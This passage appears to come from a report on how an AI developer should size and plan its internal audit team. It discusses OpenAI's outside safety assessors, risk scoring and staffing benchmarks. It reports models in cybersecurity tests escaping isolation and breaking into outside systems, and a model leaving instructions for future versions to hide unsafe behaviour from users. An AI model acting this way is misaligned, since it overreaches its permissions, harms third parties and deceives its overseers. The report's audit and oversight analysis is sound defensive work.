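OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations show what such access can look like. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

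| Assessor | What it examines | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; code, training data, unreleased models and selected staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions saved during training, test records and monitoring records from that run |
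| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models, tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers on site, who work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour, and alignment means that the model acts as its developers intend. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

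Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

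According to terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges similar limits, including access that is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will report which requests OpenAI declined, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the findings without redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace, so a developer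 needs a budget even for an unpaid assessor.

Critics object mainly to the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, calls the scopes very narrow and points out that no assessor can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. But if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer would have good reason to stay silent.

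Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety researchers, and all three now regard the agreements as a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises also appear in the assessors' own announcements.

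OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. Both sides may be right, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and still learn little about the rest of the company.

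thezvi raises the objection most relevant to a head of audit, which is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Outside assessors of this kind could reduce the days needed for the model-level audits on an assurance map, but would not reduce the days needed for governance audits. Goodfire's work would hardly count on the map, since it mostly helps the researchers who train the models.

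The agreements also give a rare labour figure, six people for four months, which is two person-years. If Apollo's staff lose as much time to leave, meetings and other duties as the invented developer's auditors, the project amounts to about 274 audit days. If they spend every weekday on it, the figure is about 520. Divided among Apollo's four questions, that is roughly 70 to 130 days each, a range that includes the 100 days assumed for a high-risk audit. This is better evidence for the assumption than a retailer's audit schedule because it concerns AI safety. However, the figure is planned time rather than a record of hours worked, and it excludes the time of OpenAI's own staff.

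### What automation saves, and what it adds

Developers can reduce the number of people they need by letting AI systems do part of the audit. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in 2026 went further than continuous auditing, because AI agents also read and interpreted the evidence.

Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, carried out that investigation and spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The agents let a very small team cover material that it could never have read itself, but the researchers didn't measure how many hours this saved or how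 many mistakes remained.

The amount of human checking needed depends on how rare a problem auditors want to rule out. Suppose AI agents search records of a model's behaviour and pass most of them as harmless. If auditors read a random sample of 300 passed records and find no problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed records contain one. At ten minutes a record, that takes 50 hours, or about six working days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would mean reading 3,000 records, which takes more than 60 working days. A single attempt by a model to disable its monitoring could matter a lot, so an auditor of a frontier developer will often want the lower limit.

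Sampling also assumes that auditors will recognise a problem when they read it. This is harder when agents write confident but unclear summaries, because someone has to go back to the original records to find out what happened.

Using a developer's model to audit that model or a closely related one raises the same problem as relying on the team under audit, because the two may share blind spots. UA.News reports that OpenAI found that one of its models, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor would want a tool from a different developer, at least as a cross-check, but that may mean sending confidential records to a competitor's system.

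AI tools can also be expensive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of AI processing a day, and some use more than $7,000. If the invented developer's auditors used $600 on each of their 1,587 audit days, they would spend about $950,000 a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue can afford that, but it belongs in the audit budget. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the head of audit to tell the board how limits in technology affect the audit team's work.

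On this evidence, a developer shouldn't cut auditor posts in the expectation that AI will replace them. Automation is more likely to let the same team examine far more records. The head of audit could try it on one audit, log the time auditors spend checking and correcting the output, and reduce the time estimates for later audits only if the total, including that work, falls.

### The time of the audited teams

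Audits also take time from the teams being audited, which separately limits how many audits a company can complete. A company could hire every auditor in its plan and still not finish the planned audits, because the engineers who understand the systems have no time left for them.

The burden differs by type of audit. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most disruptive because they can delay a release and require new test runs. Audits of surrounding systems involve critical infrastructure but usually don't delay releases, and governance audits mainly add procedures and reporting. A company can schedule different types of audit to avoid its busiest periods.

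Outside specialists don't remove this burden and may increase it. Under OpenAI's agreements, somebody has to approve the assessors' staff, answer requests for access, confirm statements and review reports for confidential information. Assessors who come for six weeks also need more explained to them than an auditor who has worked with the same team for years.

The invented developer can estimate the limit in days, as it did for the auditors. Four full audits a year of each of the four units with quarterly audits take 1,600 audit days. If each audit day takes half a day from the audited team, and all four units depend on the same 40 evaluators, the audits take 800 evaluator days a year. After leave and training, the evaluators have about 220 working days each, or 8,800 together, so the audits use about 9% of the group's time. The work may be spread unevenly, however. If only four evaluators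 understood the systems well enough to answer the auditors' questions, each would spend 200 of their 220 working days doing so.

Suppose the developer decides that audits may take no more than 5% of the evaluators' time, or 440 days. That allows 880 audit days on the four units, which is too few for the full quarterly plan, even if the board pays for more auditors. One full audit of each unit a year, followed by three repeat audits of 40 days each, would take 880 days. This would bring the total plan to 2,067 days and require about 15 auditors instead of just over 20. The developer can keep to the limit only if the four units also spread the work beyond the same few experts, for which it could train more evaluators to answer auditors' questions about each system before the audits begin.

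## Sizing the team when the risks are poorly mapped

The baseline of about 12 auditors depends on the invented developer having mapped its risks correctly. The developer may have missed risks or rated them wrongly, or its managers may assume that untested controls work.

These faults affect the size of the team differently. Nobody plans an audit for a missing risk, so each missing high-risk unit leaves the annual plan 100 days too short. Rating a high-risk unit as moderate leaves it 60 days too short. Untested controls can leave the plan almost as short as missing risks do. Managers who trust a safeguard will rate the remaining risk as low, and the auditors will then spend an average of 13 days a year on a unit that may need 100.

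Better scoring can correct a wrong rating, and a test can show whether a control works, but neither reveals a risk that nobody has thought of. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) considers omissions hard to detect with any risk assessment method, including the quantitative ones he prefers. He mentions one partial remedy, regularly comparing assessments with what actually happens. Frontier developers had an unwelcome chance to make that comparison in the summer of 2026.

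### Models that reached real systems during tests

Developers measure a model's hacking skills by giving it tasks in a test environment meant to isolate it from outside systems. They often switch off the usual safeguards for these tests to find out the most the model can do. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in such a test at OpenAI.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. PBS reported that the earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during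 one of its tests.

The companies' risk registers are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they listed test environments as a risk or how they rated it, but the public accounts give some indication of which faults were involved. OpenAI describes its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment" with very limited network access. Somebody had evidently considered that a model under test might reach other systems and had built a control to prevent it, but the control failed.

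At Anthropic, the isolation was faulty from the start. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the fault to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company provided. Again, people appear to have trusted a control without checking it well enough. The UK institute's case was different because its testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An audit of the isolation would have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to ask how the testers planned to keep a connected model within its task.

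Gaps in a developer's list of risks may also have contributed. The sample risk register that Gomez and colleagues published in December 2025 has no entry for a model that harms outsiders while being tested. The closest entry, misuse of an unreleased model inside the company, has the lowest score of the five. A developer that copied this register would have had no reason to audit its test environments. A developer that traced only attacks by outsiders using a released model would have had no reason to either, because test environments are not among the controls along that path.

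General guidance did cover the stage at which these incidents happened. The cybersecurity publication teiss points out that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends managing risks throughout a system's life, including during development and testing. *An AI Security Facepalm*, from the research firm Forrester, argues that leaders can no longer treat model testing as a low-risk exercise. This implies that some did, but Forrester gives no evidence of how AI developers had rated the risk of testing.

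The incidents also aren't enough to tell how common the problem is. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Other developers may have had no such incidents or may not have looked for them.

In practice, the invented developer can respond by listing the test environment as a separate auditable unit. At 100 days a year, this 31st unit would raise the annual plan to 1,687 days, which would still require only slightly more than 12 auditors. If another company runs the environment, the contract has to give the auditors the right to inspect it. The auditors should also examine how quickly staff react to warnings, since OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

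### When scores put risks in the wrong order

Even when a company has identified all its risks, its auditors can focus on the wrong ones if the risks are poorly rated. Many companies prioritize risks with a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

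Krisper retells an example from Cox's work in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small spills count as negligible, so they get medium priority, while the weekly spill gets high priority. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the weekly spill.

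The invented developer could make a similar mistake. The figures below are also invented, but the impact scores follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' dollar bands, which stop at $25 million.

| | Theft of model weights | Payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 3% | 60% |
| Loss if it happens | $5 billion | $12 million |
| Likelihood score | 2 | 4 |
| Impact score | 5 | 4 |
| Scores added | 7 | 8 |
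| Scores multiplied | 10 | 16 |
| Average loss per year | $150 million | $7.2 million |

Payment fraud ranks higher whether the company adds the scores or multiplies them, although its average annual loss is about one-twentieth as large. The scores are ordinal, so they rank cases without showing how far apart they are. Here, an impact of 5 stands for a loss more than 400 times as large as an impact of 4, though the scores differ by only one point. A developer that relied on these scores might audit payments every year but the protection of its weights only every two years.

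Cox argues that matrices can even do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A frontier developer's risks probably follow this pattern, with petty misuse every day and catastrophes that may never have happened. Cox also argues that a matrix's categories are no basis for allocating resources to reduce risks. The same objection applies to an audit plan that assigns 100, 80 or 40 days by category.

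Krisper proposes replacing matrices with estimated ranges and probability distributions, but developers have little data for making these estimates for rare AI risks. If the invented developer's experts could say only that the yearly chance of theft is between 0.1% and 10%, the average yearly loss would be between $5 million and $500 million. Part of that range is below the figure for payment fraud, so the board couldn't tell which risk is larger. It could see how uncertain the ranking is, though, which it couldn't see from scores of 7 and 8.

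#### The defence of simple scores

Defenders of risk matrices make modest claims for them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a matrix early in a project as a coarse sift to pick out issues that need closer analysis. It also describes the format as useful because non-specialists can understand it easily. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, adds that the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. For example, an engineer and a risk manager may discover that they disagree about a control when one scores it 1 and the other scores it 4.

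The evidence that matrices are easy to understand is mixed. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix didn't always convey information about risks better than plain text. It helped to use labels that showed the true growth between levels, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The first experiment used hypothetical floods and members of the public, so the results may not apply to a board that reads risk reports every quarter. Even so, changing the labels takes almost no effort.

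The ministry notes that when each level of a matrix is ten times the one below, the risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. It warns against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. It adds that ratings can come out too low if experts who know how the matrix works choose lower estimates to attract less scrutiny from management, or if an analyst splits one accident into several that each look less risky.

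Cox concludes that companies should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. A developer sizing its audit team can use simple scores to separate the eight low-risk units from the rest. It shouldn't use them to divide the team's time among the ten most serious units, where a single score can cover very different risks. A range and a written argument would be more informative for those units.

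### Scoring conditions instead of risks

All these methods require someone to name a risk before rating it. The Institute of Internal Auditors also describes a risk-factor method, which scores the conditions under which risks tend to arise. Auditors ask, for example, how complex a unit is, how often it changes and how long ago it had an independent review. They can therefore give a unit a high risk score without knowing exactly what might go wrong there, which makes the method useful when the risks are poorly mapped.

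In the Institute's example, auditors score each unit from 1 to 5 on six factors. Two factors concern impact and four concern likelihood, and the weights within each group add up to 100%. The total can range from 2 to 10. One unit, called Unit 2, has these scores:

| Factor | Group | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | Impact | 5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Strategic risk | Impact | 5 | 50% | 2.50 |
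| Control environment | Likelihood | 3 | 35% | 1.05 |
| Complexity | Likelihood | 1 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Assurance coverage | Likelihood | 5 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Management awareness | Likelihood | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | | **7.50** |

The control environment includes how formal the procedures are, how well managers monitor performance and how often those managers change. Assurance coverage measures the time since the last review. A total of 7.5 falls in the high band, which runs from 6.6 to 8.5.

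Unit 2's scores for assurance coverage and management awareness seem inconsistent. The 5 for coverage means that nobody has reviewed the unit in the last four years, or three years if its risks are high-impact, while the 1 for awareness means that its managers can demonstrate effective control. Without a review in that time, it is unclear who checked that demonstration.

Management awareness is an especially weak measure for an AI developer. A unit's score rises if its manager has a specific worry, and the unit gets a 2, the second-lowest score, if the manager has none. But a manager may have no concerns because the unit is safe or because nobody has looked for problems. The staff responsible for a misconfigured test environment could honestly have reported no concerns until they discovered the fault.

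This factor has a weight of 10%, so it can change a total by at most 0.4 points, and changing it alone wouldn't move any of the five units in the Institute's example into a different band. But if auditors also score the control environment mainly from interviews with the same managers, the two factors together can move a total by 1.8 points, nearly the full width of a band. The Institute's scoring still does arithmetic with ordinal numbers, so Krisper's criticism applies to it too.

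### Treating "unknown" as high risk

A developer can correct this flaw by scoring a factor as 5 until somebody produces evidence for a lower score. The Institute's example already does this for assurance coverage, since a unit that has gone a long time without a review gets the highest score whatever its condition. If the other factors were scored the same way, a team that reported no concerns would still score 5 until it produced evidence for a lower score, such as results from a test last month.

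Suppose the auditors find no evidence for Unit 2's scores on control environment and management awareness. Raising both to 5 adds 1.1 points, which brings the total to 8.6 and moves the unit into the very high band. If the managers can show test results, the unit keeps its lower scores. Managers who want fewer audits then have a reason to collect evidence, whereas under the usual scoring they have a reason to stay quiet.

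The obvious objection is that everything will become urgent in a company that has mapped its risks poorly. Krisper points out that a factor with the same value for every risk doesn't help to rank them. Assurance coverage may already be such a factor in a new audit team's first year. If no independent reviewer has ever examined any of the 30 units, each gets a 5, and the factor adds one point to every total without changing the order.

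The impact scores prevent some of this. A unit with the lowest impact scores and a 5 on every likelihood factor totals 6, which is only moderate. A poorly understood system therefore isn't rated urgent if everyone can see that it could do little harm. This doesn't work when the impact is also unknown, as it may be for a new kind of model, but a high score is probably right in that case.

A high score also doesn't have to lead to a full audit. The invented developer's head of audit might find that 10 of the 20 moderate- and low-risk units, six moderate and four low, have ratings based only on what managers believe. Auditing all ten as high-risk units would add 707 days a year, or about five auditors. Giving each a ten-day review instead would take 100 days in total.

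If the reviews find that two of the moderate-risk units and one of the low-risk units are high risk, the plan grows by 207 days a year. The reviews and new audits together take 307 days in the first year, less than half the time needed to treat all ten units as high risk. The share of units found to be high risk is invented, and a ten-day review will sometimes miss a serious fault. But the calculation addresses much of the objection, because developers can start with a short review when a unit's risk is unknown.

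### How much evidence a clean record provides

The company then needs to know how much testing justifies a lower score. It can estimate this with the rule of three, the shortcut used earlier for sampling AI-checked records. If a control passes all *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance that a control passes *n* trials in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if it fails each trial with probability *p*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small *p*, this rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so 300 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

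A 1% failure rate may be too high for a safety control, since a filter that faces 10,000 harmful requests a year would let 100 of them through. Fewer trials provide even less assurance. The shortcut is inaccurate for very few trials, but the full formula shows that a control that has passed four quarterly tests could still fail about half the time, so four good audit reports in a row give a board little evidence by themselves that the control is reliable.

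The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers try ten wordings of each of 30 harmful requests. If the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the possible failure rate rises to about 10%. The rule also doesn't cover attackers who search for a weakness instead of trying requests at random.

Anthropic's review shows how rare a serious event can be. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the company examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Fortune (2026) describes a run as one test session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment. An auditor who read 300 of these runs at random would have had a 1.3% chance of seeing an affected one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000.

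But the six runs had much in common. They belonged to three incidents, four of the runs involved the same organisation, and all six took place in one outside company's environment. Checking how that environment was connected to the internet could have revealed the fault without anyone reading a transcript. Auditors looking for rare failures should therefore examine the conditions that many runs share before they sample individual runs. This takes far fewer audit days, but it depends on someone suspecting the right condition.

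### Estimating what nobody has found

A developer can test a control only if it knows what the control is for. Finding unidentified risks might involve brainstorming sessions, interviews with engineers, studies of incidents elsewhere and attempts to break the developer's own systems. To decide how much of this work to fund, the developer needs some estimate of how many risks it has not yet found.

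Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. A company can use the same method to estimate how many risks an area contains, by having two teams search it independently and comparing their lists.

Suppose one team finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team has found 5 of the second team's 15 problems, or a third. If it has also found a third of all problems, its 20 are a third of the total, which gives an estimated total of 60. The general formula multiplies the two teams' counts and divides by the overlap, so 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. Together the teams have found 30 different problems, which leaves an estimated 30 unseen.

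The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the overlap. With four problems in common, the estimated total would be 75, and with six it would be 50. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 60 to 55, with a standard error of about 14. The developer can therefore conclude that many problems probably remain undiscovered, but can hardly tell whether the number is 20 or 40.

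Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the company also has 40 problems that neither team could have found, perhaps because both used the same tests or all their members trained in the same field. Neither team's list would change, so the formula would still give 60. The true total would be 100, with 70 problems unseen instead of 30. Even without complete blind spots, both teams tend to find the easier problems, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

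The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because they will then have few findings in common. Both teams should therefore search the same areas without seeing each other's results, but with different methods and backgrounds. A team of security engineers and a team of former accident investigators would probably share fewer blind spots than two teams of engineers. Someone also has to judge which findings are the same problem, since one team may describe as three faults what the other describes as one.

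The estimate helps to size further searches. Suppose each team spent 30 audit days, and every later team also spends 30 and finds a third of the remaining problems.

| Search (invented figures) | New problems found | Days per new problem | Estimated problems still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two teams | 30 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Third team | 10 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Fourth team | 7 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Fifth team | 4 | 6.8 | 9 |

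All five searches take 150 days, slightly more than one auditor's year, and find about 51 of the estimated 60 problems. The figures for the later searches are optimistic because problems that several searches have missed are usually the hardest to find. The developer can stop when the likely findings from another search don't justify the time, which depends on how serious the problems are. Finding one more route out of a test environment would justify another 30 days, for example, while finding ten more errors in documents might not.

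The search may take less time than the audits it leads to. If one problem in ten leads to a new high-risk unit, 51 problems add about five units, and auditing those takes 500 days every year. A board that approves discovery work should expect a request for more auditors if the search succeeds.

### The team for an incomplete map

The invented developer can recalculate its team size for different assumptions about how complete its map is. The table assumes that only high-risk units are missing, that each needs 100 audit days a year, and that one auditor still provides about 137.

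| Share of high-risk units on the map | High-risk units in reality | Audit days per year | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1,587 | About 12 |
| Three quarters | 13.3 | 1,920 | About 14 |
| Half | 20 | 2,587 | About 19 |

The number of auditors needed grows faster as the map gets worse. If the map includes three quarters of the high-risk units instead of all of them, the developer needs two or three more auditors. If it includes only half, the developer needs another five on top of that. If it included only a quarter, the developer would have 40 high-risk units and need more than 33 auditors. A developer that suspects its map is very poor therefore has much more to gain from a better estimate than one whose map has only a few gaps.

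Staffing needs also depend on the type of fault in the map. If the ten extra high-risk units were already on the map as moderate-risk, the plan would grow by 600 days instead of 1,000, and about 16 auditors would be enough instead of 19. If most of the missing units were at the model level, most of the additional auditors would have to be specialists.

The two search teams found half of the estimated problems, which might suggest planning for 19 auditors. That number is rough because a problem isn't the same as a high-risk unit, and the teams may have found less than half of the problems if they share blind spots. The table is better for showing the board a range, with the assumption behind each number.

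Hiring 19 auditors immediately would also be premature, since seven of them would have no known units to audit. Some of the seven could do discovery work, but the five searches in the example need only about one auditor's time. The developer would do better to fund the searches first and add auditors as it finds new high-risk units, provided the board agrees in advance to pay for them.

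## Comparing budgets and staffing with other companies

The invented developer's plan requires about 12 auditors, or about 19 if its risk map includes only half of the high-risk units. A board that sees this range will probably ask how many auditors other companies employ. Comparing with peers is the other usual way to size a team. It doesn't require a risk map, but most published figures come from banks, manufacturers and public bodies, whose auditors do quite different work.

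### How to build a benchmark

A benchmark ratio is a peer company's figure divided by a measure of its size, such as auditors per 1,000 employees. To build one, a company chooses its peers, decides who counts as an auditor, calculates each peer's ratio, and checks how much the ratios vary. The peer companies below are invented.

| Peer (invented) | Employees | Auditors | Auditors per 1,000 employees |
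|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2,000 | 4 | 2.0 |
| C | 4,000 | 6 | 1.5 |
| D | 5,000 | 20 | 4.0 |
| E | 8,000 | 8 | 1.0 |

The median ratio is 2.0 auditors per 1,000 employees, which would give a company with 3,000 employees six auditors. The lowest ratio among the five peers would give it three, and the highest would give it 12. A board that saw only the median might conclude that 12 auditors are twice as many as the company needs, although one of the peers has that many relative to its size.

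The result also depends on which staff are counted. If 12 of company D's 20 auditors are contractors who test financial controls, a developer might reasonably leave them out. D's ratio then falls to 1.6, which becomes the median, and the benchmark falls from six auditors to about five.

The invented developer has to use the same definition when it counts its own team. Under its co-sourcing plan, it would employ nine generalists, two specialists and a head of audit, and buy nearly one full-time equivalent of work from contractors. Its team would therefore be 11, 12 or 13 people, depending on whether the count includes the head of audit and the contractors.

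Comparing audit teams relative to employees, revenue or assets means assuming that the need for auditing grows with that measure, though none of the three reflects how dangerous a model is. The number of employees roughly reflects how many people and processes there are to check. Revenue reflects what the company can afford, and assets reflect what it could lose, which makes assets a natural choice for banks.

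Real figures can vary even more than the invented ones. About ten years ago, Mary Driscoll of the benchmarking organisation APQC described data on 252 companies in the magazine CFO. Relative to company size, the quarter with the leanest audit teams had about one-sixth as many audit staff as the quarter with the largest. Driscoll called the lean companies "top performers" and thought it better to do the job with relatively few employees, though she also advised finance chiefs to check whether the team had the right skills and covered emerging risks. Her advice makes sense if the job gets done. But a developer with hardly any auditors would also rank among the top performers, because staff numbers alone don't show whether the job gets done.

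IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit Benchmarking* (2025) calls benchmarking "an imprecise science" and recommends using it only as a guide, alongside other factors.

### What surveys of audit teams report

The most recent large survey is the *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* by the Internal Audit Foundation, which works with the Institute of Internal Auditors. Between 23 October and 2 December 2025, 373 heads of audit responded, 84% of them in the United States, 13% in Canada and 3% in the Caribbean. The table shows the average number of full-time equivalents in their teams, including outside staff.

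| Type of organisation | Up to 5,000 employees | 5,001–10,000 | 10,001–50,000 | More than 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 7.7 | 17.0 | 27.7 | 72.8 |
| Publicly traded, outside finance | 7.7 | 13.8 | 23.6 | 81.7 |
| Privately held, outside finance | 4.7 | 13.5 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Financial services | 8.8 | 51.0 | 104.6 | 320.0 |
| Manufacturing | 4.6 | 11.0 | 23.1 | 83.6 |

The invented developer, with 3,000 employees, belongs in the first column. The average team size there is 7.7 for all respondents, but the column also includes organisations with fewer than 500 employees, so a company with 3,000 would probably have a somewhat larger team.

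Audit team size varies much more by industry among larger organisations. With 5,001 to 10,000 employees, a financial company has 51 auditors on average and a manufacturer has 11. Some of these averages come from few companies, since only 29 respondents worked for privately held organisations outside finance. This probably explains why private organisations with 10,001 to 50,000 employees have smaller audit teams on average than those with 5,001 to 10,000.

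Larger organisations also tend to have fewer auditors per employee. Organisations with 5,001 to 10,000 employees average at least 1.7 auditors per 1,000 employees, while those with over 50,000 average fewer than 1.5. A developer that copied the ratio of one of the largest technology companies would therefore probably have too small a team.

The survey also shows that little of this work resembles AI safety assurance. On average, respondents allocated 9% of their audit plans to cybersecurity and 8% to other IT. Financial reporting took up 16% on average, and 30% at organisations subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial controls. If an average team of 7.7 people divided its time this way, about 1.3 of them would work on cybersecurity and IT. Only about 2% of respondents, or roughly seven organisations, came from the information industry.

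The survey reports changes in budgets but not their dollar amounts. In 2025, 19% of respondents had their budgets cut, up from 11% the year before. The share who considered their funding insufficient for their responsibilities rose from 22% to 30%.

For a ratio of budget to revenue, a developer has to use an older survey, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Internal audit in 2022* (2022). It collected 264 responses in the UK and Ireland in January and February 2022, and 85% of the heads of audit who took part said their budget was 0.5% of revenue or less. Of the teams, 53% had five auditors or fewer, 54% had a budget of up to £500,000 a year, and only 5% had more than £5 million.

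That figure is an upper limit for most of the teams, so it doesn't show what a typical team spends. A company that spends 0.01% of its revenue on internal audit is in the same group as one that spends 0.5%. The Chartered IIA also warns that no benchmarking report can establish what a best-practice audit department looks like.

Surveys of heads of audit also miss companies that have no audit team, so they can overstate the average team size. *The use of internal audit by Australian companies*, by Goodwin-Stewart and Kent, analysed 450 listed companies that had answered a survey in 2000, when internal audit was voluntary in Australia. Only 154 used internal audit, and 39 of those outsourced it completely. The 115 companies with their own team had an average of 5.3 auditors. If the 296 companies without internal audit are included as zeros, the average falls to about 1.5.

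Both averages are correct. The higher one, which leaves out companies with no internal auditors, is more useful to a developer that has already decided to have a team. The lower one, which includes those companies, is closer to what companies did when no rule required internal audit. If some AI developers have no internal auditors, anyone who publishes an average for the industry will have to say whether it includes them.

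### What explains the size of audit teams

Researchers have used regression to find out why audit teams differ so much in size. Regression estimates how team size changes with one characteristic of a company when the others stay the same. It also produces R², the share of the variation in team size between companies that the model accounts for.

*Factors Associated with U.S. Public Companies' Investment in Internal Auditing* (Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan, 2005) analysed internal audit budgets at 217 mid-sized companies. Budgets were higher at companies that were larger or had more debt, more inventory or stronger cash flow. They were also higher in the financial, service and utility industries, and where the audit committee reviewed the audit budget. Companies that outsourced more of the work had lower total budgets. The link with cash flow suggests companies spend partly according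 to what they can afford, so a benchmark based on their budgets reflects their wealth as well as their risks.

Later work added characteristics of the audit team itself. Anderson, Christ and colleagues (2012) surveyed 173 public and private companies for *A post-SOX examination of factors associated with the size of internal audit*. Teams were larger at companies with more foreign subsidiaries, a more experienced head of audit, an IT auditing mission and more sophisticated audit technology. Teams were smaller where more of the auditors held the profession's main certificate and where outsiders did more of the work. The association between better technology and larger teams is relevant to developers that hope to replace auditors with AI tools, though it doesn't show that one caused the other.

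Two studies give coefficients that a developer can apply. Eulerich and Lohmann (2022), in *Information Asymmetries and Intra-Company Monitoring*, used complete answers from 283 companies in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Goodwin-Stewart and Kent used data from 115 Australian companies with their own audit teams.

| Difference between companies | Difference in auditors | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more employees | +1.1 | Eulerich and Lohmann |
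| Finance or insurance instead of another industry | +6.9 | Eulerich and Lohmann |
| Audit committee or supervisory board signs the audit plan | −2.5 | Eulerich and Lohmann |
| 100 more auditable units | +0.7 (not statistically significant) | Eulerich and Lohmann |
| Twice the total assets | +1.1 | Goodwin-Stewart and Kent |
| One more business segment | −1.7 | Goodwin-Stewart and Kent |
| One of the five largest accounting firms as external auditor | −2.9 | Goodwin-Stewart and Kent |

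The result for auditable units is the hardest to reconcile with risk-based planning. If companies sized their teams from an audit plan, those with more units to audit should have noticeably more auditors. In this sample, the relationship is weak after controlling for the number of employees. Companies may be setting team sizes by habit or general company size and then fitting the plan to the team. But they may also define units differently, since the number of units ranged from 1 to 650 and one company may count as a single unit what another counts as ten.

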